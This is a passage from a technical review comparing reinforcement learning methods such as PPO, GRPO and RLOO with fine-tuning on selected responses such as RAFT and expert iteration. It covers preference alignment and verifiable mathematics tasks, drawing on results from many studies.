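SuperHF repeats the selection even more often. The model writes 16 responses to one prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains on it once before moving to the next prompt. The loss also has a KL penalty. Mukobi and colleagues compared SuperHF with PPO, using LoRA for both. The prompts came from Anthropic's dialogues, questions collected for WebGPT and a set of machine-written instructions.

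Starting from a version of LLaMA already trained to follow instructions, SuperHF reached a clearly higher reward than PPO. A second reward model, trained on different prompts from the first, measured this reward. SuperHF also had the highest Elo rating of eight models when GPT-4 compared their responses, but it won only 45% of direct comparisons with the PPO model.

That 45% comes from about 20 comparisons, since the researchers spread 640 over 28 pairs of models. Other results in the same set are strange. For example, the original LLaMA beat Alpaca 73% of the time, although Alpaca was rated much higher in another of the researchers' tests. The direct comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better, and the stronger evidence for SuperHF is its reward score.

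### Using every response

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether the trouble with PPO lay in reinforcement learning or in PPO's own complications. They argue that PPO's safeguards against unstable updates are largely unnecessary when training starts from a good language model. Their preferred method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), has no value function and no clipping. It samples $k$ responses to a prompt and gives each one the weight

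$$r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r(x,y_j)$$

which is the response's own reward minus the average reward of the others. For the four responses about the blue sky, with rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2, the weights are 2.67, 1.33, −1.33 and −2.67. These have the same proportions as GRPO's. RAFT would use only the first response.

The comparison between RLOO and RAFT is unusually clean because both methods generate the same number of new responses and score them with the same reward model. They differ mainly in what they do with the responses that don't score highest. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's responses to the original ones in the dataset.

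| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

With equal numbers of samples, RLOO beat RAFT in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.3 points with two samples and 2.4 with four. RAFT beat PPO in every comparison, even with two samples. So whether the study supports reinforcement learning over selection, the method RAFT uses, depends on whether we look at RLOO or PPO.

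Ahmadian and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal drift from the reference model. With a weak KL penalty, RLOO and RAFT drifted equally far, and RLOO had the higher reward. With stronger penalties, RAFT had a lower reward than RLOO and drifted further. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the scores, RAFT lost more reward than RLOO, probably because noise can change which response ranks first. Dong and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that ranking ignores the exact size of the scores.

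The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgements, which the researchers did not check against people's preferences. Human evaluators might not find the same differences of one or two points between RLOO and RAFT.

### Responses from a stronger model

Another way to get better training examples is to have a better model write them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* to question some of the gains developers credited to AI feedback, in which a language model rather than a person compares the responses.

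At the time, researchers commonly ran SFT on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from GPT-4. The second stage usually helped a lot. But GPT-4 also writes better answers than GPT-3.5, so Sharma and colleagues ran SFT on GPT-4's own answers and skipped the preference training. They used the same prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and tested several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. GPT-4 judged the resulting models' answers against those of text-davinci-003.

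For most base models, preference training with DPO raised the win rate by more than ten points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. SFT on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model. Training on GPT-4's preferences after SFT on GPT-4's answers made little further difference. The pattern was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

They explain this with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions. A strong teacher mostly picks actions around the 80th percentile of quality, and a weak student around the 40th. Imitating the teacher gives a better average result than training the student on preferences between its own actions, because the student hardly ever tries the best ones. If the student did try them, preference training could do better than imitation.

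*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports a similar effect on a narrower task, answering from a supplied text. The starting models seldom produced the wanted answer during training, so GRPO had few good samples to reinforce. SFT and DPO both helped more.

This supports the idea that imitation can replace preference training if the examples are good enough. It doesn't show that a model can get such examples by selecting from its own responses. Somebody also still has to train the stronger model. Sharma and colleagues warn against applying the result to human feedback. People may recognise a detailed, accurate answer more easily than they can write one, so their preferences can be more useful for training than their demonstrations.

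### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Model and data | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, 10,000 human comparisons | Crowdworkers, 805 instructions | PPO 55.1%, expert iteration 45.7%, SFT on preferred responses 37.9% |
| Dong and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, Anthropic dialogues | Seven people, 100 prompts | RAFT 44 wins, the higher-scoring PPO model 32, 24 ties |
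| Mukobi and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, dialogues and instructions | GPT-4, about 20 comparisons | SuperHF won 45% against PPO |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B, Reddit summaries | GPT-4 | RLOO 77.9%, RAFT 73.2%, PPO 67.6%, DPO 66.6% |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, Anthropic dialogues | GPT-4 | RLOO 64.1%, RAFT 63.3%, DPO 61.9%, PPO 32.0% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Several base models, ShareGPT prompts | GPT-4, 805 instructions | SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers plus GPT-4's preferences |

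Much of the disagreement comes from researchers using the same name for different procedures. "SFT on preferred responses" can mean training on the winners of single human comparisons, on the best of 32 responses as scored by a reward model, or on responses from another company's best model. Training on the winners of single comparisons did badly in AlpacaFarm, while the other two kinds of data did well elsewhere. Stricter selection also helped within one method in the RAFT experiment, where increasing the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 16 to 32 raised the reward from 2.18 to 2.25 to 2.33.

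The source of the samples also mattered. When Dong and colleagues applied RAFT to GPT-Neo, a weaker model with 2.7 billion parameters, its reward rose from −1.23 to 0.21 after training on its own responses and to 0.74 after training on LLaMA's. Preference training may be less sensitive to the source. Sharma and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on comparisons that included its own responses and reached a win rate of 71.1%. The win rate was still 68.5% when the comparisons instead included responses from Llama 7B, a much weaker model.

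The number of rounds may explain why RAFT did well with only two samples while Binary FeedME, which also kept the better of two, did badly. In theory, ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 equal best-of-1024. Ahmadian and colleagues ran RAFT for hundreds of steps with fresh responses, whereas Binary FeedME used one fixed set. Mukobi and colleagues tested this directly and found that the average reward tended to fall as they collected responses to more prompts between updates, and was lowest when they generated all the responses in advance.

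More rounds don't always close the gap. On a counting task with a verifier, *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found that GRPO beat a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 10.9 points, and that three rounds recovered only about 30% of the difference. Some evidence also suggests that fresh samples help even without new human judgements. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) derived a reward from an SFT model, ran PPO with it, and reported better results than SFT on the same demonstrations.

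PPO's position in the table depends heavily on how well the researchers got it to work. It came first in AlpacaFarm, where Dubois and colleagues adjusted a standard implementation in several ways, such as starting the value function from the reward model's parameters, which worked much better than starting it from the SFT model's. In the SuperHF experiments, PPO needed months of tuning and hundreds of training runs. In one set of runs with varied settings, only 15% of the PPO runs increased the reward, compared with 85% for SuperHF. Sharma and colleagues tried five PPO settings, and the best added 3.4 points to the win rate, whereas DPO added 14.4. They suspect their limited computing budget was the reason.

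PPO's score of 32.0% on dialogue in the study by Ahmadian and colleagues looks like the result of another failed run. Its responses averaged about 16 tokens, which leaves little room for useful advice, compared with about 60 for RLOO and RAFT. Beating such a model shows that a selection method is easier to use, which matters to developers, but it doesn't show that the method can match PPO when PPO works.

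Length may also have affected the judging. In AlpacaFarm, people preferred the longer of two responses 62% of the time and responses that contained lists 69% of the time. The method that wrote longer answers won in all three experiments. PPO beat expert iteration in AlpacaFarm, and RAFT beat PPO in the other two, where RAFT's answers were about 22% longer on average in one and 62 tokens against 16 in the other. Longer answers may really have been more useful, since the starting model in AlpacaFarm often wrote just one sentence. The longest answers don't always win, though, as DPO wrote the longest dialogue responses in Ahmadian and colleagues' study, at 104 tokens, and still ranked below RLOO.

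Later evaluations are designed to remove this effect. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as the judge, reports a length-controlled win rate. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), a statistical model separates the influence of length from that of quality, then estimates how often each response would win if both were equally long.

Controlling for response length can change the measured benefit of training by about 15 points. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen3 chat model with four billion parameters against a reward model. GRPO cut the average response from 3,147 to 1,756 characters. The ordinary win rate rose only from 69.4% to 72.2%, while the length-controlled rate rose from 59.4% to 77.1%. The experiment did not compare GRPO with a selection method, but the change is larger than PPO's 9.4-point lead over expert iteration in AlpacaFarm, which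 was measured without controlling for length.

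## Do the methods match when answers can be checked automatically?

Some of the disagreement between the preference experiments came from imperfect reward models and judges rather than from the training method. Mathematics and programming tasks avoid most of this problem because a verifier can compare an answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Both methods can then train on the same nearly error-free score, and researchers can also use it to evaluate the results.

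The theoretical targets of the two methods are also closest when answers can be checked automatically, so any difference in accuracy must come from the practical details of training.

These results are evidence about the optimisation step, not about learning from human feedback. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) point out in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* that RLHF has to optimise an unreliable reward model, while a verifier gives a reliable reward. A method that does best on mathematics could therefore still be the worse choice for dialogue.

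Even a simple answer checker can make mistakes. While preparing *Is it RL or Data?*, Lakshya Chaudhry found that an early version of the checker marked 3,326 correct answers as wrong in a run of 49,600 because it rejected common formats such as bold type. Chaudhry fixed this before training any models.

### Expert iteration against PPO

Havrilla and colleagues trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on two sets of school mathematics problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. For expert iteration, the model generated 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers removed wrong and duplicate solutions, then ran SFT on the rest. They restarted each round of training from the pretrained model, which they found crucial for the best results. For PPO, the model received a reward of 1 for each correct answer.

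| Test and starting point | Model size | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after SFT on worked solutions | 7B | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| | 13B | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| GSM8K, no SFT | 7B | 5% | 31% | 32% |
| | 13B | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| SVAMP, no SFT | 7B | 6% | 58% | 44% |
| | 13B | 5% | 69% | 51% |

Expert iteration won four of the six comparisons and lost the other two by one point. After SFT, it used about ten times as many samples as PPO, although both took about a day to train.

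The researchers attribute this to how little either method explored. A 7B model with half the usual SFT solved 76% of the GSM8K test problems in at least one of 96 attempts, compared with 80% after expert iteration and 77% after PPO. Both methods mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, so PPO had little chance to benefit from finding new solutions.

They also tried a form of conditional training, labelling each step of a solution "good" or "bad" depending on how often continuations from that step reached the right answer. The resulting models scored 45% and 51% on GSM8K, below expert iteration. When the researchers let the model write its own labels, it often wrote valid steps after "bad", so it had apparently not learned what the labels meant.

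### RAFT, PPO and GRPO on a large set of problems

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared more algorithms on about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT trained the model only on the correct answers. The researchers tuned each algorithm separately and measured average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

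| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Plain REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Repeated DPO | 48.8 | not reported |

RAFT scored about the same as PPO on the Qwen model and a point lower on Llama. It scored 4.0 points lower than GRPO on Qwen and 2.5 points lower on Llama. RAFT++, a modified version, scored almost as high as GRPO.

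RAFT++ changes how the model learns from a batch of answers after its first update. By then the model differs slightly from the version that wrote them. Let $s_t$ be the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the batch began. For each correct answer of $T$ tokens, RAFT++ minimises

$$L_{\text{RAFT++}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min(s_t,\; 1+\epsilon)$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the loss stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by 20%, whereas ordinary SFT would keep raising it for as long as training on the batch continued. The ratio and the clipping both matter. When Xiong and colleagues used the ratio without clipping, the model did worse than with plain RAFT. Ahmadian and colleagues, however, had found clipping largely unnecessary.

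This is PPO's clipped loss with an advantage of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. So RAFT++ learns only from selected responses, but it is not ordinary SFT. Its near-tie with GRPO suggests that training on wrong answers added little to final accuracy here. Comparing plain RAFT with GRPO better measures what a developer loses by using ordinary SFT. On the Qwen model, limiting the updates closed 3.8 points of that 4.0-point gap without using any wrong answers.

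RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, slowed after about 100 iterations, and then fell behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, which fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. A model with low entropy writes similar solutions each time, so it is less likely to find a better one. To test this explanation, the researchers raised the upper limit from 20% to 28%, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise further. On the Llama model, this kept entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ later in training. This supports their explanation, although the higher limit also allows larger updates.

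### Discarding problems with no correct answer

If all four answers to a problem are wrong, RAFT has nothing to train on and skips the problem. GRPO skips it too, because every answer's reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. Plain REINFORCE, which here gave wrong answers a reward of −1, lowers the probability of all four without a correct answer to make more likely.

When Xiong and colleagues removed these problems from Llama's REINFORCE training data, the reward rose substantially. Removing problems with four correct answers had little effect by itself. Removing both kinds gave accuracy of 56.4 on Qwen and 28.5 on Llama, about the same as GRPO. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, gave almost no further improvement. Xiong and colleagues conclude that most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes from discarding problems.

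One of their own tests makes this conclusion less certain. Subtracting the average reward for each problem also gives an all-wrong group a weight of zero, yet this version did not improve on plain REINFORCE, as it should have if discarding these groups were enough. One possible reason for the difference is that removing the problems altogether also changes the size of each update, because the loss averages over a different number of answers.

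### Is GRPO a form of supervised fine-tuning?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO with a verifier reduces to a filtered, iterative form of SFT. Suppose a share $p$ of the sampled answers to a problem is correct. GRPO then gives every correct answer the same advantage and every wrong answer the same negative advantage:

$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

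All the tokens in an answer share its advantage. If we leave out the KL penalty and assume that clipping has no effect, the first update on $G$ answers is

$$\frac{1}{G}\left[A^+ \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{correct}} g(y) \;+\; A^- \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{wrong}} g(y)\right], \qquad g(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The quantity $g(y)$ is the direction in which SFT on $y$ would move the model. GRPO therefore runs SFT on the correct answers and SFT in reverse on the wrong ones. If one answer in ten is correct, that answer gets a weight of 3 and each wrong answer gets −0.33.

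Samineni and colleagues' own method gives correct and wrong answers equal and opposite weights. It keeps GRPO's clipping and skips problems whose answers are all correct or all wrong. *NFT* (2025) proves that a supervised loss that uses both correct and wrong answers has the same gradient as GRPO when the samples come from the current model.

The algebra is right, but it stretches the meaning of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which ordinarily never trains a model to make an example less likely. The same rewriting works for any policy gradient method, because every such update is a weighted sum of SFT directions. Whether GRPO matches fine-tuning on selected responses depends on how training goes without the wrong answers, which the researchers also tested. They drew five fresh answers per problem throughout training, on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach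 a target.

| Test | Model | GRPO | Correct and wrong answers, equal weights | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 62.0 | 63.1 | 57.3 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
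| Countdown | Llama-3.2-3B | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |

On GSM8K, training on correct answers alone scored 2.6 to 4.7 points below GRPO. With about 1,000 test problems, any one of these gaps could be partly chance, but all four favor GRPO. On Countdown, the results ranged from 6 points above GRPO to 18 points below it. There is stronger evidence that the researchers' own version matches GRPO, since it scored within two points of GRPO in six of the seven comparisons. But that version is closer to reinforcement learning than to selecting responses for fine-tuning.

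They also report that the methods scored similarly with two larger models on GSM8K. One, a 7B DeepSeek model built for mathematics, scored 0.07% before training and 82% to 84% afterwards. It is very unlikely that such a model got almost every school problem wrong, so the checker probably rejected the format of its answers, and training mostly taught it the right format. Similar scores on such a test therefore show little about which method is better at teaching mathematics.

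Training on the best answers alone can also fail outright. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight answers per problem.

| Model | Before training | RAFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.5 | 14.1 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.1 | 67.0 | 71.0 |

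The smallest model's answers shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps of RAFT. Carrino and colleagues attribute this to the absence of negative feedback. But in Samineni and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen model of the same size learned from correct answers alone without collapsing. The reward may have contributed to the collapse. It gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for following the required format, and RAFT kept the highest-scoring answer even when all eight were wrong. A weak model would therefore often train on a wrong answer that had the right format. Keeping only correct answers would have prevented this.

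### A controlled comparison with few problems

*Is it RL or Data?* tests whether a model needs reinforcement learning if SFT can use the same problems and verifier. Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and the standard for success before training. The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned to solve number puzzles. In a typical puzzle, it has to take the whole numbers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the median.

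For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each problem from the starting model in a single round, then ran SFT on all the correct ones. GRPO sampled new answers at each of its 300 steps. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for SFT on each set of problems but used a single published recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning of SFT is unlikely to explain GRPO's lead.

| Training problems | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
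|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| 73 selected from the mixed set | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

The starting model scored 67.3%, so one round of selection hardly changed its accuracy, and GRPO's lead was about as large as GRPO's whole improvement over the starting model. Only the comparison with the 10.9-point lead was part of the registered plan. GRPO used more samples in that comparison (19,200 against 14,016), but it led by nearly as much in the other two, where the sample counts were equal.

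GRPO's answers were longer and more often hit the length limit, which counted as a failure. Even if every cut-off answer from the SFT models had been correct and every one from the GRPO models wrong, GRPO would still have led by at least six points. When Chaudhry doubled the limit for the selected set, its lead grew to 15 points.

Samineni and colleagues offered one explanation for longer answers after GRPO. The standard loss divides an answer's advantage by its length, so each token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each token in a short one. In their Countdown tests, wrong answers grew longer under the methods that trained on them, but not when the model learned from correct answers alone. Chaudhry's version of GRPO did not divide by each answer's length, and the answers still grew, so the division can't be the only cause.

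### Why choosing better problems did not help

The 73 selected problems were those the starting model had solved at least once, but not every time, in eight attempts. GRPO can learn from these problems, and it learns nothing when every attempt gets the same reward. Chaudhry had predicted that training SFT on the same problems would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, SFT scored 2.7 points lower than when trained on the full mixed set. Testing the same model on another computer could change its score by up to 2.3 points, so this result shows that selecting problems didn't help, but not that it did harm.

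The selection removed 20 hard problems and seven easy ones. In 192 attempts per problem, the starting model had found a correct answer to at least 15 of the 20 hard ones. SFT could have learned from these answers, but the selection rule discarded them because it was designed around GRPO's groups of eight.

The problems GRPO learns from also change as the model improves. On the mixed set, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end. A one-time selection of problems can't adjust to that change.

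Most of GRPO's improvement on the mixed and selected sets came from hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the starting model scored 29%, the SFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. SFT had few examples of hard problems. In the mixed set, they made up about a third of the prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers, because Chaudhry did not limit the number of answers per problem. A limit might have narrowed the gap between SFT and GRPO.

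The experiment covers one kind of synthetic puzzle, one model and at most 100 training problems. GRPO beat this form of selection in that setting, but it might not beat every form.

### One set of samples or fresh samples every time

Chaudhry's results look inconsistent with those of Xiong and colleagues, who found a gap of four points or less. The most important difference is probably when the models wrote their training answers. RAFT drew new answers from the current model in every iteration, while Chaudhry's main SFT models made four or eight passes over a single set written by the starting model. Xiong and colleagues' first 100 iterations used about 102,000 problems, or 12% of those available, so training did not need to repeat any problem.

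SFT on correct answers follows the policy gradient only while the answers come from the current model, so fresh samples should help. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that rejection-sampling fine-tuning with answers from the current model did about as well at first as with answers from the starting model, then moved clearly ahead. GRPO did better still. However, GRPO's rewards came from a reward model, while a simple rule selected the answers for fine-tuning, so the remaining difference may not come from the training method.

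Chaudhry's test of fresh samples was limited. Three rounds of selection recovered about 30% of the 10.9-point gap, but they used only three sets of samples, compared with GRPO's 300. The three-round model also trained on more answers and for more steps, so fresh samples may not explain all of the improvement.

Training on new answers from the current model does not always make the two methods perform equally well. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to reduce strings of letters to a single letter using replacement rules. Both methods used the same problems and learned from the current model's answers. Fine-tuning on selected answers improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving.

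The gap was largest on the hardest problems, where the model had to combine several rules into one step to finish within its length limit. Selection also produced shortcuts, but many broke the rules. The verifier checked only the format and the final letter, so an answer could contain an invalid step and still pass. Abdulsalam and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with selection on a full-sized language model.

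The table shows GRPO's lead over methods that trained only on selected answers, in percentage points. A negative number means that selection did better.

| Experiment | Training problems | When selection drew new answers | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is it RL or Data?*, one round | 73 to 100 | Never | 8.4 to 10.9 |
| *Is it RL or Data?*, three rounds | 73 | Twice | 7.7 |
| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT | About 860,000 | Every iteration | 2.5 to 4.0 |
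| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ | About 860,000 | Every iteration | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Samineni and colleagues, GSM8K | 7,500 | Every iteration | 2.6 to 4.7 |
| Samineni and colleagues, Countdown | 8,000 | Every iteration | −6.3 to 17.9 |

These experiments also differ in their models, tasks and number of problems, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from fresh samples alone. To measure that, researchers would need to repeat Chaudhry's experiment but sample new answers for selection at every step. With fresh samples, selection usually came within five points of GRPO, but the gap was much larger on Countdown and the letter puzzles.

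## What does reinforcement learning add when it does better?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why reinforcement learning often does better than fine-tuning on selected responses: it also trains on bad responses, it keeps sampling from the current model, and learning to judge responses may be easier than learning to write good ones.

### Training only on wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested two halves of reinforcement learning separately. A verifier gave each answer a reward of +1 or −1. One model learned only from its correct answers, which is close to fine-tuning on selected, freshly sampled responses. Another learned only from its wrong answers, so training never directly made a correct answer more likely. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on 7,500 mathematics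 problems, writing eight answers each time they were given a problem.

The table gives pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
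| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the model that learned only from wrong answers scored within a point of the one trained with PPO. The model that learned only from correct answers did slightly worse at pass@1, and with four or more attempts per problem it solved fewer problems than the model did before this training. The AIME results at pass@256 are less informative because the highest and lowest scores differ by only four problems out of 30.

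To see how a model can improve without being shown a correct answer, suppose the next token could be A, B or C. A leads to a wrong answer, while B and C both lead to correct ones. The model gives each token a score, called a logit, which determines its probability. Up to a common factor, one sample changes the logits like this:

| Token | Probability | Change after a wrong answer using A | Change after a correct answer using B |
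|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Suppose token A is wrong and tokens B and C are equally correct. Punishing A raises the probabilities of B and C in proportion to how likely each already was, whereas rewarding B lowers the probability of C. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is why learning from wrong answers preserves alternative solutions.

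This can't be the full explanation, because the model will sometimes sample C and get a reward for it. Averaged over all the samples the model might draw, both kinds of training change the logits of A, B and C by the same amounts (−0.24, +0.18 and +0.06), because their rewards differ only by a constant.

The difference between the two models must therefore come from practical details, such as having only eight samples per problem and making several updates on each batch. Chance probably matters a lot, because if B happens to come up and C doesn't, rewarding B makes it more likely to come up again, and the model can drift towards one solution. Punishing wrong answers has no such effect on the correct ones. This fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that entropy falls faster when a model learns only from correct answers.

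In principle, then, repeated selection could give the same benefit by drawing many samples per problem and making one small update on each batch. Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

These results may also depend on the model. When Qwen3-4B was trained with its long reasoning mode off, learning from wrong answers raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with that mode on, while learning from correct answers brought no improvement. The model already had the ability, so discouraging wrong answers was enough to bring it out. In a weaker model, the probability taken from one wrong answer might mostly go to other wrong answers. Even the Qwen models got worse after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, but including the correct answers at a tenth of the weight prevented this.

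### Finding the step that went wrong

A verifier's judgment of a whole answer gives little information about the individual steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) ran SFT on 19,000 long solutions that all ended in a wrong answer, taken from a dataset of outputs from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. The trained model scored about 42% on AIME 2024, against 10% for the standard instruction-following version of the same Qwen model. SFT on correct solutions scored only 5 to 10 points higher. Much of the gain probably came from copying R1's way of reasoning, but wrong solutions evidently contain many steps worth imitating.

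Correct solutions can also contain bad steps. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) studied how this affects fine-tuning on selected responses. The researchers had GPT-4 and Gemini write new mathematics problems with solutions, and ran SFT on these. The resulting model then attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers fine-tuned the original pretrained model on up to four correct solutions per problem.

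At first, this selection gave the same improvement as doubling the number of problems and solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini, partly because solutions by a similar model are easier for a model to learn. But adding more correct solutions to the same problems stopped helping, and on GSM8K it eventually did harm. Setlur and colleagues suspected that the cause was irrelevant or mistaken steps that the verifier couldn't detect. When they deliberately inserted such steps into solutions that still reached the right answer, the model trained on them did worse than the one that had written the solutions.

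Their remedy was to use wrong solutions to find out which steps matter. Let $Q_i$ be the chance of reaching the right answer after step $i$, estimated by having a model continue from there several times. The advantage of the step is the change it makes:

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

If the chance of success falls from 60% to 10% at some step, that step has an advantage of −0.5 and is probably where the solution went wrong. The researchers cut each wrong solution off at its worst step and used DPO to make the shortened solution less likely relative to a correct one.

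The result matched an eightfold increase in the original data, while selection matched a twofold increase. By the researchers' fitted curves, eight times the data lowers the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, so the improvement is smaller than "eightfold" suggests. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones, as DPO normally does, did not improve on SFT. So the wrong solutions helped only once the researchers had located the mistakes in them.

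GRPO doesn't locate mistakes either, since it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. But it samples many new answers, and a good step should appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so some of the errors in crediting individual steps average out.

Setlur and colleagues prove that, with pairs constructed in a particular way, DPO on single steps has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that maximises

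$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\sum_i e^{A_i/\beta}\, \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

The weights $e^{A_i/\beta}$ are always positive, so this is SFT with a different weight on each step. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a step that lowers the chance of success from 60% to 10% gets a weight of 0.37, and one that raises it from 60% to 90% gets 1.8. Fine-tuning could therefore gain this benefit too if it selected good steps rather than whole responses, although estimating each step's value takes many extra samples.

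Some wrong answers are also more useful for training than others, but fine-tuning on preferred responses makes no direct use of them. According to *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), each additional wrong example can improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional correct one during one critical phase of training, and near misses are especially useful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

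### Fresh samples from the current model

Preference training can be offline, on a fixed set of pairs, or online, on new responses that the current model writes throughout training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the two using the same loss, a relative of DPO called IPO. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges, and a smaller model trained on its judgements labelled the online pairs. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets.

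Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better just because it sees more varied or better responses. They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new model on them offline. This model did hardly any better than one trained on the original offline data, except on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Shuffling the pairs only a little did no harm, so the samples just have to be roughly up to date.

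Replacing IPO with SFT on the better of two responses changed the result. Online training still beat offline training on two of the three datasets, but training on the shuffled data now did about as well as online training. For this form of selection, the benefit came from having responses by a series of improving models, and the order of the responses mattered little. A developer can't have those responses before training starts, but can produce them during training by repeating the selection.

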